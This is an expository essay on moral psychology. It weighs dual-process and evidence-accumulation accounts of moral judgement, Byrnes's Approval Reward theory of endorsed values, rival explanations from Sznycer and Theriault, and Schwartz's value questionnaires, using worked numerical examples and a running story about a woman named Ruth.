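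Haidt accepts that private reasoning can change people's minds, but thinks it rarely does. He thinks people more often change their minds when someone else's argument makes the case look different and so produces a new intuition. Byrnes similarly thinks that a new thought brings a new evaluation, but the two differ over how far people can change their minds by thinking alone. If Haidt is right, Ruth was more likely to change her mind while talking to her cousin than while rereading the letter.

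An intuition that people cannot justify may still be well founded. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) argues that moral intuitions come from the same general learning that gives humans and other animals a working model of their surroundings. Some of the evidence comes from rats. When a rat that knows a maze reaches an important junction, activity in its mental map briefly runs ahead down the alternative paths. When the rat rests, the activity concentrates on parts of the maze it has explored less, and also traces shortcuts it has never taken. Railton also cites research suggesting that infants evaluate people and actions from a standpoint other than their own. If quick evaluations draw on models this rich, an intuition can take other people's interests into account and depart from the norms a person grew up with.

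On this view, the people who condemned the siblings may have been responding to a real danger. Nothing went wrong in the story, but they may have sensed from their experience of families that something easily could have, without being able to put this into words. The rat studies show only that quick evaluation can draw on a model of the world, not that any particular moral intuition does. Still, they undermine the pairing of quick reactions with model-free evaluation and slow ones with model-based evaluation, because a rat at a junction looks ahead in much less time than a person needs to read a dilemma.

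### Answers given before there is time to think

On the correction view, accepting the death of one person to save several takes deliberation, so people who give that answer should start out by refusing. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested this in four studies by asking for two answers to each dilemma. Participants first gave whatever answer came to mind, with a tight deadline and a complex visual pattern to memorise, which left them little capacity to deliberate. They then answered again, taking as long as they liked.

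*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) gives approximate figures for a two-response experiment of this kind. The last row of the table is what remains after the other three.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 5% |

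Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5 per cent had been utilitarian from the start, so most people who accepted the sacrifice were not correcting an initial refusal. De Neys reports that other researchers have found the same pattern in moral dilemmas and in choices between keeping money and sharing it.

In the same figures, thinking for longer raised the utilitarian share from about 79 to 85 per cent. About half of the initial deontological answers changed (11 out of 21 percentage points), compared with about one in sixteen of the initial utilitarian ones (5 out of 79). So correction does occur in the direction Greene predicted, but it explains only a small part of the utilitarian answers. However, the sacrifices in these dilemmas must have been much easier to accept, on average, than the push in the footbridge case, and correction may matter more where the first reaction is stronger.

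Participants may have deliberated a little before the deadline. De Neys accepts that no experiment can exclude this, because dual-process theories don't specify how many seconds of thought count as deliberation. Tighter deadlines and harder memory tasks have typically left the results unchanged. People who refuse the sacrifice also seem to notice the case for it. They take longer and feel less confident when saving more lives requires a killing than when refusing to kill also saves more lives, as when the choice is whether to kill five people to save one. This happens even when a memory task leaves them little room to deliberate.

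Other experiments have people answer each dilemma only once and vary how much they can think beforehand. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), 543 people who had to answer quickly gave utilitarian answers to 48.6 per cent of dilemmas, compared with 45.3 per cent for 559 people who had to wait. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the correction view predicts. A memory task had no significant effect either. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) cites several experiments in which such tasks did reduce utilitarian choices, and describes the question as still debated. A meta-analysis of 68 studies with 14,003 participants found that more opportunity to deliberate raised utilitarian judgements by 0.06 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Correcting for missing unpublished studies brought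 the estimate close to zero.

Utilitarian answers take longer on average, which once seemed to favour the correction view. Jonathan Baron and Burcu Gürçay pointed out that people are slow to give any answer that is unusual for them, so a fair test has to compare the two answers where both are equally likely. They estimated how inclined each person was to give utilitarian answers and how strongly each dilemma discouraged them, then compared response times at the point where these two balance. The correction view predicts that utilitarian answers should still be slower there, because some of them began as refusals. Across 26 experiments, the estimated difference was close to zero, at 0.0008 on a logarithmic scale, with a confidence interval from −0.017 to 0.019.

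Studies that tracked the mouse pointer while people made choices support the same conclusion. If people correct a first reaction, the pointer should swerve from refusal towards acceptance more often than from acceptance towards refusal, but researchers found no general difference in how often the two occurred.

Baron and Gürçay found that people who leaned towards utilitarian answers were slower whichever answer they gave. The researchers suggest that reflective people may come to favour such answers over the years, as they question rules they learned as children, and so already hold these views when they arrive at the laboratory. If so, an hour-long experiment could miss most of the effect of reflection. Ruth's immediate reaction to the next letter may already be shaped by the thinking she does this week.

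Some evidence connects reasoning with utilitarian answers, as Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. This link is compatible with Baron and Gürçay's suggestion, because people who reason well may have settled their views long ago. *Pulling the lever in a hurry* (2024) found that people made more utilitarian choices and responded more slowly in trolley-like dilemmas than in other dilemmas, and takes this to support a dual-process account. But the slower responses could have come from people who accepted the sacrifice, people who refused it, or both. Participants also found the trolley-like dilemmas more unpleasant, which the dual-process account did not predict.

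What people think about may matter more than how long they think. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, participants who considered the reasons for their choices became more responsive to moral rules but not to consequences (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*). On the correction view, reflection should have made them more willing to break a rule for the greater good. Byrnes's account can explain the result, because someone looking for reasons will think of rules, and those thoughts have valences too. However, it could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

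Quinlan and Cohen object to inferring a mental process from a person's answer. If half the participants accept a sacrifice and half refuse, some may be guessing, some may be asking what a good person would do, and some may be trying to save the most lives and getting it wrong. They add that nobody has specified how the two supposed processes compete. If the first process to finish decides the answer, the slow one can't delay the fast one, but if the brain waits for both, refusals should be slow too. Their objection also limits what Bago and De Neys can show, since a quick "utilitarian" answer may come from a simple preference for saving more people rather than from weighing lives.

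Greene now accepts that neither answer is reliably faster, but still thinks different processes produce them. The best evidence for this comes from people with brain damage. In one study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, accepted harmful sacrifices more often than other people did and had weaker emotional responses. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which supports memory and imagination, have tended to refuse such sacrifices. This comes close to meeting Woodward's test for a mechanism, since damage to the two regions shifts people's answers in opposite directions.

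The patients show that the considerations come from different places, but not that the brain has two ways of deciding. A court that hears an accountant and an eyewitness can reach its verdict by one procedure, even though losing either witness could change the verdict. Greene agrees that both answers come to mind quickly and that the brain needs further processing to choose between them. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) goes further and argues that the contributions of reason and affect differ more in degree than in nature. De Neys leaves that question open and thinks the case against the correction view doesn't depend on it.

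### One process that gives two answers

Evidence-accumulation models describe exactly how a brain might choose between considerations that conflict. In the simplest version, the brain keeps a running total, which starts at zero. At each moment it adds the value of every attribute it is considering, multiplied by the weight that attribute has for the person, along with some random noise:

x(t + dt) = x(t) + (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …)dt + noise

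Here x is the total, each a is an attribute such as taste, each w is its weight, and dt is a very short time. The sum in brackets is the drift rate, which is the speed and direction in which the total would move without noise. The person accepts the option if the total rises to an upper threshold and refuses it if the total falls to a lower threshold equally far from zero. The thresholds are further from zero for a cautious person and closer for someone in a hurry.

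Suppose someone is offered a slice of cake. Its taste adds 2 per second to the total from the start. Its effect on health subtracts 3 per second, but the brain starts counting it only after 0.2 seconds. Ignoring noise, a person with a threshold of 0.3 eats the cake, because the total reaches 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 after 0.15 seconds, before the brain starts counting the effect on health.

With a threshold of 0.5, the same person refuses. After 0.2 seconds the total is 0.4, which is not enough to accept. Health then begins to count, and the drift rate becomes 2 − 3 = −1. The total falls back to zero at 0.6 seconds and reaches −0.5 at 1.1 seconds. In the model, the brain adds up evidence in the same way as before, and the only difference is how much it needs before stopping. An observer might say that the person felt tempted and then overcame the temptation, but the model has no second process that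 overrules the first.

Considering health earlier can have the same effect as being more cautious. If health entered after 0.1 seconds, the total would have reached only 0.2 by then, and even the person with a threshold of 0.3 would refuse, at 0.6 seconds. Extra time changes the decision only when the later considerations outweigh the earlier ones. If health took away only 1.5 per second, the drift rate after 0.2 seconds would still be positive, at 0.5, and the person with the higher threshold would eat the cake at 0.4 seconds.

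The delay in the example is realistic. Sullivan and colleagues tracked the mouse pointer while people chose between foods, and worked out when taste and health each began to affect its path. On average, taste did so about 195 milliseconds earlier. Differences in this timing explained between 13 and 39 per cent of the variation in people's self-control. This fits the idea that some people give in to cake because they start to consider health too late, rather than because they care about it less. But the finding is a correlation, and people who often resist cake may become quicker to consider health through practice.

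Hutcherson and colleagues applied the same kind of model to generosity. While having their brains scanned, 51 people repeatedly chose between $50 each for themselves and a stranger, or a different split. They gave up money for the stranger's benefit in roughly a fifth of their choices, and these choices were slower on average than selfish ones. A single running total with one weight for each person's money reproduced this pattern, so generous choices can be slower even if people are not correcting a selfish impulse.

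Suppose a person gives their own money a weight of 1 and a stranger's a weight of 0.4. An offer that costs the person $10 and gains the stranger $30 is worth −10 + 0.4 × 30 = +2. An offer that costs $20 and gains the stranger $10 is worth −20 + 0.4 × 10 = −16. The total moves slowly towards accepting the first offer and quickly towards refusing the second, so the generous choice takes longer. A person who gives the stranger's money a weight of 1.2 values the first offer at +26 and accepts it quickly. The model therefore predicts who will be generous slowly and who will be generous quickly, unlike the general claim that generosity takes self-control. The model also implies that some generous choices are mistakes, because noise can push a slightly negative total up to the threshold for accepting.

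Moral dilemmas seem to fit as well. Baron and Gürçay simulated their response times with a model of this kind, and reproduced the main features by assuming that people inclined towards utilitarian answers also need more information before they give any answer. They matched the overall pattern but did not fit the model to individuals, so this shows only that such a model could work. The model may also explain a result that Quinlan and Cohen describe, in which a demanding memory task made people less willing to kill one person to save five but had no effect when the number saved was 500. Saving 500 lives should push the total up so strongly that some interference makes little difference. Researchers who apply the model to moral judgement still have to explain the thresholds. *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* used the model to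 study 122 people's judgements of how others shared, and found evidence that their caution had several distinct sources.

These models make Byrnes's position more precise by adding to it. Byrnes says that the relative strengths of competing thoughts help determine what a person does, but he gives no rule for combining them over time. A running total is one possible rule. Another is that only the current thought counts, so a person acts as soon as a thought has a sufficiently positive valence. An experimenter could compare the two by presenting the same considerations in different orders to people who have to hear them all before choosing. The order should make little difference if people keep a running total, but the last consideration should have most of the influence if only the current thought counts.

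A running total is also compatible with two systems. Taste might come from an impulsive system and health from a reflective one, with both contributing to a single decision, much as Strack and Deutsch propose. The models support a common scale and a common way of deciding, but they don't show whether everything that goes into the total has the same source.

### Where a new consideration comes from

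In the cake example, somebody had to supply the +2, the −3 and the 0.2 seconds. In a typical experiment, participants rate each food for taste and health, and researchers estimate the weights from the participants' choices. The model can then explain why the same person eats the cake when hurried and refuses it when not, but it doesn't explain why health matters to this person, why it matters as much as it does, or why the total left out the feelings of the friend who baked the cake.

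For Ruth, this gap matters more than the arithmetic. The council's letter didn't mention her cousin, who couldn't find a landlord. Thinking of the cousin could push her total towards accepting the hostel, but until she did, more time alone wouldn't move it for that reason. Byrnes suggests that thinking about one side of a question can remind a person of the other. Railton's rats mentally explore paths they have never taken, so a brain can also put together possibilities that memory alone wouldn't provide. Haidt would expect other people to bring up new considerations. Each of these could explain how a consideration comes to mind, but not why it then has weight.

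The models also cover only single decisions. An accumulator ends with a decision about one slice of cake, and in the standard version the total resets to zero for the next. Ruth's conclusion at the weekend was more general, and she expected it to hold even when it was inconvenient. For it to last, the weights she would bring to later decisions must have changed, and the models have no rule for changing them. Temporal-difference learning has one, but it normally changes values in response to what happens, and that week the hostel was still an empty house. If value can pass from one thought to another, as Byrnes proposes, sympathy for her cousin could have made the thought of the future residents less unpleasant. But Ruth also asked herself what sort of neighbour she would be if she fought the plan, and that question could influence her only if she already cared what sort of neighbour she was.

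## How social approval and self-image could shape the values people report

During the week after the letter, Ruth asked herself what sort of neighbour she would be if she fought the hostel. Byrnes thinks that questions like this get much of their force from other people's opinions, including those of people who aren't present. If that is right, approval influences what people endorse as well as what they say, which may be why the values people report tend to sound better than how they behave.

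### How a smoker can sincerely promise to quit

Because speaking is an action, people state a value when the thought of saying it has positive valence. Byrnes argues in *Valence & Normativity* that when someone is about to say "I'm going to quit smoking", thinking about the listener brings self-reflective thoughts to mind, while future cravings are vague and distant. Byrnes therefore expects self-image to influence what people say they value much more than what they do, even when they fully intend to follow through.

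Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that smoking has a sensory valence of +8 for a particular smoker and a self-image valence of −6, and that quitting has the same values with the signs reversed. When the urge strikes, 0.8 of the smoker's attention is on the sensations and 0.2 is on self-image. In conversation the proportions are the other way round. Using the weighted average that Byrnes proposes for the brain's guess at a thought's valence:

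Smoking, during the urge: 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.4 − 1.2 = +5.2

"I will quit", in conversation: 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × 6 = −1.6 + 4.8 = +3.2

The smoker lights up at four o'clock and at six sincerely promises to quit. The smoker's tastes and self-image are the same, but their attention has shifted. The reasons for and against smoking balance when the sensations get 3/7 of the attention, or about 43 per cent. If the smoker's daughter walks in during the urge and the sensory share drops to 0.4, the total for smoking becomes 3.2 − 3.6 = −0.4, and the smoker doesn't light up.

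The −6 could come from practical concerns or from Approval Reward. A smoker who wants to stay healthy will notice that the craving gets in the way and will come to dislike having it, even without caring what anyone else thinks. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes treats Approval Reward as the main source of people's preferences about their own desires.

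### From a friend's face to an imagined audience

Byrnes attributes Approval Reward to a circuit that also produces three other kinds of social reward. *Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the four by whether the brain treats the other person as a friend or an enemy, and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
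|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy | Approval Reward: it feels good when they are pleased with you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes describes the circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). Suppose a friend makes eye contact with Ruth. Hardwired detectors in her brainstem, which respond to faces, voices and eye contact, switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of another person". For a fraction of a second, her brain stops attending to the state of her own body. If the idea of delight becomes active in that moment, it is because the friend looks delighted. Ruth's brain has learned from her own past pleasures to predict pleasure when that idea is active, so it predicts pleasure now, while the brainstem signal marks the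 pleasure as someone else's.

The circuit then turns the friend's apparent pleasure into reward for Ruth. For an enemy it reverses the sign. It also scales the result by arousal, the jump in alertness on recognising someone, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes gives no formula, but the description amounts roughly to a product:

reward ≈ friend or enemy (+1 or −1) × arousal × apparent pleasure

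Suppose a neighbour and a boss are both Ruth's friends, and both look displeased (−2). If arousal is 1 for the neighbour and 3 for the boss, the neighbour's frown counts as −2 for Ruth and the boss's as −6. The same frown from an enemy as important as the boss would count as +6.

So far, this explains why Ruth would want her friends to be happy, but not why she would want them to be happy with her. According to Byrnes, the strongest triggers, such as eye contact or someone coming over to say hello, tend to occur when the other person is thinking about her. She therefore gets much of this reward when a friend feels good while thinking about her, and she learns to want that in particular.

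Byrnes uses an example about spiders to explain how imagined company, like real company, can produce rewards. Genes can build a detector for a spider in plain view, but not for one that a person only knows is nearby. If only the visible spider produced a negative reward, people would soon learn to avoid that reward by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain also learns to predict the detector's response, and that this prediction can set off the innate reaction by itself. The thought of a hidden spider then produces a real negative reward, and the fear lasts. Similarly, someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment gets the reward at that moment, even when alone.

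Imagining a friend's approval gives only a faint version of the pleasure of getting it, but people can imagine it at any time. Byrnes would not be surprised if some people thought about how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. Byrnes equates the resulting pleasure with pride, and describes feeling an urge to reread a blog post after somebody important had praised it, which Byrnes eventually attributed to imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

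Byrnes holds that people regard a desire as truly theirs when the thought of having it is pleasant, and as an intrusive urge when that thought is unpleasant. Such a self-reflective thought presents a person as if from outside, much as somebody else would see them, so it easily brings an observer's reaction to mind. For example, someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone will, among friends who admire the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, think of walking as what they really want and of reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends they will think the reverse, though the two motives may be just as strong as before. Byrnes expects the same division to predict what people use willpower for and what they would change about themselves if they could.

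On this account, when Ruth asked herself what sort of neighbour she would be, she was imagining how people she respects would see her, and the reward was real even though nobody was looking. But approval does not only favour the values people report. The student who asked about her values might have admired "second chances", and the neighbour with the petition would have been pleased to get a signature. Approval Reward could have produced both the answer on Monday and the signature on Thursday, with Ruth thinking of a different person's approval each time.

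### Other explanations for the same lean

Other researchers agree that people's accounts of themselves lean towards what others admire, but explain it differently. Evolutionary thinkers such as Robert Trivers have proposed that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others. For example, a smoker who believes their own promise to quit will be more convincing than one who doesn't. Byrnes rejects a dedicated instinct for self-deception as implausible neuroscience. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) similarly object that evolutionary explanations of this kind describe the benefits in detail but explain little about how the brain produces the behaviour. The benefit might still be real. Natural selection could have favoured Approval Reward partly because sincere promises persuade people, so the two ideas conflict only if self-deception needs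 a separate brain mechanism.

Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people find reasons to believe they are the sort of person others admire because they would like it to be true. Byrnes used to accept this explanation but now thinks the mechanism is subtler. For example, a smoker may know how strong the craving is and how many attempts to quit have failed. This person has no false belief for motivated reasoning to explain, yet may still hate having the craving. On Byrnes's account, the hatred is a real preference, which affects what the smoker does whenever they are thinking enough about their self-image.

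The best data come from research on pride and shame. Sznycer, in *Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (2019), argues that these emotions evolved to manage how much other people value us. In this account, pride rewards acts that raise a person's value to others, and shame limits the damage when discrediting information might spread. Many psychologists have held instead that the emotions depend on how people judge themselves, so that someone feels proud when a success fits the person they want to be.

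In the studies Sznycer reviews, some participants rated how proud they would be of achievements such as finishing first in a marathon, and others rated how highly they would think of someone who did these things. The researchers used 25 scenarios in each of 16 countries. Depending on the country, the second group's average ratings accounted for between 52 and 81 per cent of the variation in the first group's average pride. Similar studies in the United States, India and Israel found that shame tracks how badly local audiences would think of an act, and also how badly foreign audiences would. These are correlations between averages, so they don't show that any one person's pride matches other people's opinions this closely. But they make it hard to believe that self-judgement develops independently of what others value. In experiments, people have also felt shame when others mistakenly thought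 they had broken a rule, even though they knew they had done nothing wrong.

Byrnes's theory predicts all of this too. Sznycer takes the agreement between countries as evidence of an innate system for estimating social value that adjusts partly to local information. Byrnes could reply that people everywhere want generous and capable neighbours, so anyone who learns from approval will come to feel proud of similar things. Sznycer thinks pride serves to raise a person's standing, whereas Byrnes thinks pleasing a friend is rewarding in itself and higher standing is a side effect. Byrnes considers this a minor dispute because both views predict much the same behaviour.

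Sznycer's and Byrnes's accounts may predict different feelings in someone who smokes a cigarette alone, when nobody will ever find out and nobody else is harmed. Sznycer suggests that anticipated shame depends on the probability of being caught, which here is zero. People can feel guilty about things they do in secret, but Sznycer thinks guilt responds to giving too little weight to the welfare of someone who matters to us. The smoker should therefore feel little shame or guilt. Byrnes expects some discomfort to remain because imagined disapproval doesn't require a real chance of discovery, just as a person sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may stay anxious while knowing that it can't get out. Byrnes also expects people to break more rules when they are sure of getting away with it, so the test is whether the discomfort disappears completely.

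Theriault and colleagues offer the explanation that differs most from Byrnes's, because it needs no special social drive. They begin with energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's supply, and on their account surprises are expensive because the brain has to process the error and revise its predictions. If a woman they call Amelia does something unexpected, the people around her change their behaviour, and she finds them harder to predict:

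e ∝ |b − p|

Here b is what Amelia does, p is what the other person predicted she would do, and e is the prediction error she receives from that person. The larger the gap between b and p, the more unpredictable her surroundings become, which uses up her energy and often feels unpleasant. Amelia learns this from experience and begins to feel uneasy before she acts against someone's prediction. The researchers call this unease a sense of should. It explains why she phones her father on his birthday, even if he would never punish her for forgetting.

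Theriault and colleagues distinguish the sense of should from the pursuit of a good reputation and from moral obligation, in which someone acts on a personal value even against what others expect. They start from Adam Smith's remark that a desire for approval would only make people want to appear fit for society. To be really fit for it, he thought, they also needed a desire for "being what ought to be approved of". Byrnes's account can explain part of this second desire. Ruth's friends can't read her mind, but the circuit that rewards her responds to her own thoughts. If she fakes kindness and imagines her friends knowing it, the thought is unpleasant.

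The two theories make different predictions if the smoker's friends have heard the promise before and expect another relapse, but would be delighted to be wrong. Approval Reward would motivate quitting, while the sense of should alone would motivate smoking the cigarette everyone expects. But the sense of should better explains conformity that nobody admires, such as holding back a cough in a quiet hallway. Both motives may well exist, as Theriault and colleagues say of reputation-seeking and the sense of should.

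Theriault-Brown, in *Our brains use morality to save energy* (2026), extends the idea to people who die for a cause. Explanations based on reputation generally assume that people will live to enjoy it. Theriault-Brown instead suggests that people may accept death because giving up their deepest principles would force the brain to rebuild its whole model of who they are. This argument doesn't work against Byrnes, because imagined admiration is rewarding before the sacrifice, whether or not the person survives. The energy account has its own difficulty, which is that the sense of "should" is intrinsically fragile, as Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021) describe it in *The epistemic value of conformity*. One reason to agree with them is that people can make their surroundings predictable in other ways. Ruth, for example, could prevent surprises from her neighbours by avoiding them altogether.

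### Weak points and possible tests

The smoker's attention weights were chosen to reproduce the gap between what the smoker does and says, but other numbers reproduce it equally well. Suppose attention is always split equally, and the sensory valence of smoking is +8 during the craving but only +2 after a cigarette. Smoking then scores 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = +1 during the craving. An hour later, quitting scores 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 6 = +2. The smoker does and says the same things as before, but now because the craving changes, while attention stays constant.

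An experimenter could tell these explanations apart only by measuring attention separately from the choice it is meant to explain. The mouse-tracking studies of food choice did something similar when they estimated how soon taste and health began to affect a decision. An experimenter could also ask smokers to state their intentions during a craving. If Byrnes is right, speaking should shift their attention towards self-image, and many should still say that they want to quit. If only the strength of the craving matters, with the weights in the second example, they should not say so until they have smoked.

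The brain circuit is hypothetical. Byrnes is confident that the brain has innate detectors for other people and learns to predict their responses, but calls the specific proposals about social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that are supposed to register friend or enemy. Byrnes guesses that they are among the hundreds of small cell groups in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps control hunger, and that most of these groups remain unstudied. Researchers could look for the signal that means "another person" by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing its outputs, and examining each place they reach. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes acknowledges that a single circuit producing so many social motives would be elegant, but that there could just as well have been two, three or seven circuits.

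In Byrnes's experience, the same person often has a lot of sympathy but little wish for approval, or the reverse, which is unexpected if a single circuit produces both. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* explains this by saying that people differ in what tends to trigger the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger seen across the street, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will get most of the circuit's reward while others are thinking about them, and will grow up wanting approval more than other people's happiness. This is an explanation after the fact, but researchers could test it by measuring people's arousal in the two situations and comparing it with their motives.

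A reader of Byrnes's work raised a different problem, arguing that approval could keep people punishing dishonesty but that something else must have started the practice. Approval Reward can explain why people follow a norm that others already admire, and even why they punish those who break it, if they know that punishing will show others that they support the norm. But if nobody had ever punished dishonesty, nobody would expect to win approval by doing so.

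Byrnes replied with a two-step account. First, people get angry over ordinary conflicts. Suppose Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth wants sushi, but their parents will buy only one. When Beth pushes for sushi, she makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards "enemy", and Alice gets angry and punishes her. Second, everybody learns from such conflicts that people get angry at those who do things they consider bad. Carol, who admires Doris and knows that Doris values honesty, can then show her own commitment to honesty by getting angry at a liar. Doing so feels good because she expects Doris to notice.

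The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the brain decides who is an enemy, which Byrnes had not worked out. The reply also concedes the main point, because it attributes the first punishments to hostility, not approval. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives approval an earlier role, proposing that approval and disapproval worked as reward and punishment from early in human history and so started the spread of norms. But it defines a norm as only a regularity in behaviour, and a regularity can spread without anyone feeling entitled to enforce it. Other researchers propose a dedicated norm system, which Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes as a set of mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who don't. That would explain enforcement directly, but it requires assuming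 another innate system.

Social approval has a harder time explaining people who reject the values of everyone around them. Byrnes says that they have usually found somebody else to admire, such as a historical figure or a film character, or have learned to admire authenticity itself. People are selective about whom they admire. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes gives the example of earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Most people used to assume that anyone who claimed to do this was lying. Byrnes thinks it became more common because a community formed in which people admire it.

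Explaining the desires people endorse by their wish for approval risks circularity, because a theorist can always look back and find an admired person who would approve. Sznycer makes the same criticism of theories that explain shame by the breaking of norms, because without an independent way to tell what the norms are, a researcher can infer a norm from each case of shame and then use it to explain that case. Byrnes earlier held that people want approval from those they admire, but in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* says that they want it from anyone whose dealings with them feel important, such as a boss they only mildly like, unless they see that person as an enemy. To avoid circularity, researchers would have to first find out who matters to a person, perhaps by measuring arousal, and then predict which desires the person endorses.

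A commenter on *6 reasons* reported replacing the vague figure whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character they had designed. They had been, in their words, "pathologically selfless", but they began to feel pride in doing things that benefited themselves, and the deaths of people they loved stopped affecting them. This is one person's account of a deliberate and rather drastic change, and other things may have changed as well, but it is what the theory predicts if the imagined audience helps determine which desires feel right.

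The most direct test would be to study people with weak Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks sociopaths fit this description, because their arousal is chronically low and arousal scales the whole circuit. In the smoker example, suppose half of the −6 comes from approval and half from worry about becoming ill. Without approval, smoking during the urge scores 6.4 − 0.2 × 3 = +5.8, up from +5.2, while the promise to quit scores −1.6 + 0.8 × 3 = +0.8, down from +3.2. Weak Approval Reward should therefore change what people sincerely say much more than what they do during a craving.

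Finding the right people to test is difficult. The psychologist Abigail Marsh told the podcast host Yascha Mounk that clinicians and researchers no longer use the term "sociopath". They do study psychopathy, which they usually identify with a checklist. Wonderly explains in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason* that the checklist has twenty items, each worth up to two points, with 30 as the usual threshold. Two people could both reach 30 with only ten traits in common. One item is a lack of realistic long-term goals, which fits Byrnes's view that people manage to save for a car mainly because they feel proud of saving in the meantime. Another is a grandiose sense of self-worth, which is harder to explain if self-image depends on imagined admiration. However, Byrnes allows for a separate drive to be feared, which might produce a grandiose self-image without any wish to be liked.

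Low arousal would also weaken Sympathy Reward, and Byrnes says in *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for* that it leads to boredom and thrill-seeking. A difference between psychopathic people and others could come from any of these effects. It would be more informative to compare people in the general population who differ in how strongly they react to being looked at, but not in how strongly they react to someone else's pain.

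### What a special social drive would leave of "one mechanism"

If Approval Reward exists, immediate reactions and reflective values can still share a scale. The smoker example depends on a shared scale because it adds the pleasure of a cigarette to the shame of being a smoker. Reactions and values could also share a process, with the brain evaluating "I am someone who smokes" in the same way as it evaluates the smell of tobacco. But the self-reflective thought also requires the person to have a self-image and some idea of what other people admire, and the reward system must respond to an imagined audience.

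On Byrnes's account, the two share an origin only in the reward system as a whole. If Theriault and colleagues are right, the link could be closer, because felt obligation would come from the same need to manage the body's energy that underlies hunger and tiredness. The brain would then need no special drive to make Ruth care what her neighbours expect. Their account leaves out personal moral values, though, so it would explain the pressure Ruth felt when the neighbour held out the petition but not yet her belief in second chances.

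Byrnes's account has an important gap as a single theory of immediate reactions and reported values. Under his account, the outcome of a conflict between an urge and an endorsed desire depends on where attention goes, but there is no rule for predicting that. Approval Reward also can't supply the content of a value. It might explain why Ruth wanted to be someone her friends would admire, but if they had admired toughness on crime, the same drive would have pushed her toward that instead.

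## What people's reports of their values measure

When the student asked Ruth what she valued in a community, her guess at the student's reaction may have shaped her answer. Psychologists who study values try to reduce that influence by giving everyone the same questionnaire. Even then, Ruth might recall a value she has held for years, work out an answer while reading the question, or pick whatever makes her look good. If she recalls a stored value, she should answer in much the same way years later, and people who know her well should be able to guess what she will say. If she works out an answer on the spot, it should change with whatever she is thinking about at the time. If she wants to look good, her answer should lean towards what people around her admire.

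### Schwartz's questionnaires

Much of the research uses questionnaires by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. Power, which means control over people and resources, conflicts with universalism, which includes tolerance and justice for all people. The council's letter brought Ruth's universalism into conflict with security, another of the ten values, which includes safety in one's immediate surroundings.

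In the 21-item version, respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". *Strangers in a Strange Land* reproduces one of the items for power, which describes a man who thinks it is important to be rich and wants "a lot of money and expensive things".

Each value has two or three items, and its score is the average of the answers to them. Some people say that almost everything is like them, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring the scores by subtracting the person's average across all the items. Suppose Ruth scores 5 out of 6 for universalism and her answers average 4.5. Her centred score is +0.5. A neighbour who scores 4 for universalism, but whose answers average 3, gets +1.0. Ruth agreed more strongly with the universalism items, but the neighbour gave universalism a higher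 priority relative to other values.

With so few items, the scores are imprecise. Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, measures how well the answers to one value's items agree. Schwartz reports an average of 0.57 for the 21-item version and 0.77 for a newer one with 57 items. The short version is good enough to compare large groups, but a small difference between Ruth's score and her neighbour's could easily be noise.

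Schwartz's earlier questionnaire has people rate the importance of abstract values such as "equality" and "wealth". Schwartz points out that this assumes people have already put their values into words and can consult them directly. With the descriptions of people, respondents only have to recognise somebody like themselves. But "I am like that person" is a self-reflective thought, so if Byrnes is right, Ruth's wish for approval could affect her answers even when she fills in the form alone.

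People tend to rate their own values as better than other people's. In *On being better than average in values*, Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026) asked 993 people in the United States, China and Malaysia to rate their own values and those of "most other people". On a six-point scale, the 361 Americans rated their own benevolence, or care for people close to them, at 5.06 on average and other people's at 4.54. They rated the importance of power at 2.99 for themselves and 4.07 for others. Malaysians also thought other people cared more about power than they did, but rated their own benevolence almost the same as other people's (4.81 and 4.80).

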